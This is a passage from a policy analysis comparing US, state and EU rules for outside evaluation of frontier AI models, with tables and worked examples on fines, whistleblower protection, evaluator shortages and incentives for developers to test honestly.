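Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or keep the main risks outside the audit's scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the experience in Gujarat supports the objection. Auditors there falsified results even though the old system set formal qualifications and limited repeat business.

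The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls work, whereas a halt rule would need independent testing of whether a model has crossed a trigger.

Other US federal measures don't fill this gap. A June order invited developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't block a release. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but a model can cross a trigger without causing one.

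California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires an outside audit. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and allows fines for negligent as well as intentional violations.

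| | Who chooses the outside evaluator | Evaluator's access | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, which also pays | No legal right | None under the accord | Nothing new |
| California, SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | No legal right | $1 million per violation | Bans retaliation against staff who handle major safety risks; requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
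| New York, RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | No legal right | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | General state labour law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company under the Code; the AI Office for its own evaluations | The Code calls for the version with fewest safeguards; the AI Office can demand access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors |

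These penalties differ enormously in how well they deter. Suppose a developer saves $100 million in delays by hiding that it crossed a threshold, and that hiding this costs nothing. With a fine of $1 million, honesty is the better financial choice only if the chance of detection is at least 99%. If the developer has a turnover of $40 billion, a European fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, and a chance of about 8% is enough. But if hiding avoids a halt that would cost $10 billion, even the European fine requires a chance of 89%. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of being caught, and California could count several false statements as separate violations.

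Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection cheaply, because the people who ran a test know its result. California's special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trained the model but had no safety role might have to rely on the state's general labour law. An employee also needs something unlawful to report, and a weak test may be lawful if the developer described it accurately.

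SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects a developer whose careful test missed something, but it might not protect one that ignored its own engineers' warnings. A court would have to decide what was reasonable.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of evaluators

In Gujarat, the researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. A thorough evaluation of a frontier model costs far more, especially if it involves extra training, but still much less than building the model. Desai worries that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers. A rule could avoid most of this problem by covering only the largest developers, as California does with many of its duties, but a small company whose model reached a dangerous ability would then be exempt.

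Secrecy is a more serious objection. An evaluator with full access could leak a model's weights or carry one company's methods to another. If a regulator assigns evaluators, companies can no longer hire only people they trust. They could keep the right to object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, with the regulator picking the replacement. The evaluator could also give its full findings to the regulator and publish a shorter version. The public can check very little when a company decides what to redact, as METR's review of Anthropic showed.

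There may also be too few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI evaluation, by contrast, requires people who can draw out a model's abilities, and developers compete to hire them. Desai points out that audit firms know how to examine controls and records and technical evaluators understand models, but neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. A central fund could attract more people by paying well, but training them would take time. Rechecks would add to any shortage because the second team needs the same skills as the first.

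### Penalties that discourage looking

The hardest objection to penalties is that they give developers a reason not to find out what their models can do. One possible answer is a safe harbour, which waives the fine for a developer that tests its models properly and reports what it finds. Another is to require thorough testing and penalise developers that don't do it.

The invented developer from earlier sees a 40% chance that a thorough test would show a crossing. A halt would cost it 1,000 and safeguards would cost 30. Suppose that crossing also carries a fine of 100, that the test is free, and that nobody will discover a crossing unless the developer looks for it. The table shows the developer's average cost under different rules.

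| Rule | Thorough test, halt trigger | Thorough test, safeguards trigger | No thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 for a crossing | 440 | 52 | 0 |
| Safe harbour from that fine | 400 | 12 | 0 |
| Safe harbour and a duty to search, with a fine of 600 and 80% detection | 400 | 12 | 480 |
| Safe harbour, and an untested model counts as above the trigger | 400 | 12 | 1,000 under a halt trigger, 30 under a safeguards trigger |

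If crossing the threshold requires a developer to add safeguards, a safe harbour that waives the fine removes most of the reason to avoid testing, because the fine is larger than the cost of complying. If crossing it requires a halt, the safe harbour hardly helps, because developers fear the halt much more than the fine. Waiving the halt as well would solve that problem, but it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

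A duty to search works better because inspectors can check whether a developer ran a test much more easily than they can check what its model can do. In the example, a fine of 600 is enough to make searching the cheaper choice. Treating an untested model as above the trigger has the same effect without a fine, if the regulator can enforce the halt.

Either rule would make the developer search, but not necessarily report what it found. If it ran the test alone and had a 20% chance of being caught hiding the result, the penalty needed to deter hiding would be 3,975, as in the earlier example. If an outside team ran the test and sent the results straight to the regulator, raising the chance to 90%, a penalty of about 106 would be enough. A duty to search therefore needs an independent evaluator, as well as a minimum standard of testing like the EU Code's.

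The shortage of evaluators would then matter more. If an untested model counts as above the trigger and only a few teams can test it, developers may have to stop while they wait their turn, even if their models are harmless. They would press for quicker and cheaper evaluations, and a regulator that gave in could end up with audits like Gujarat's old ones, which paid auditors too little to take the measurements.
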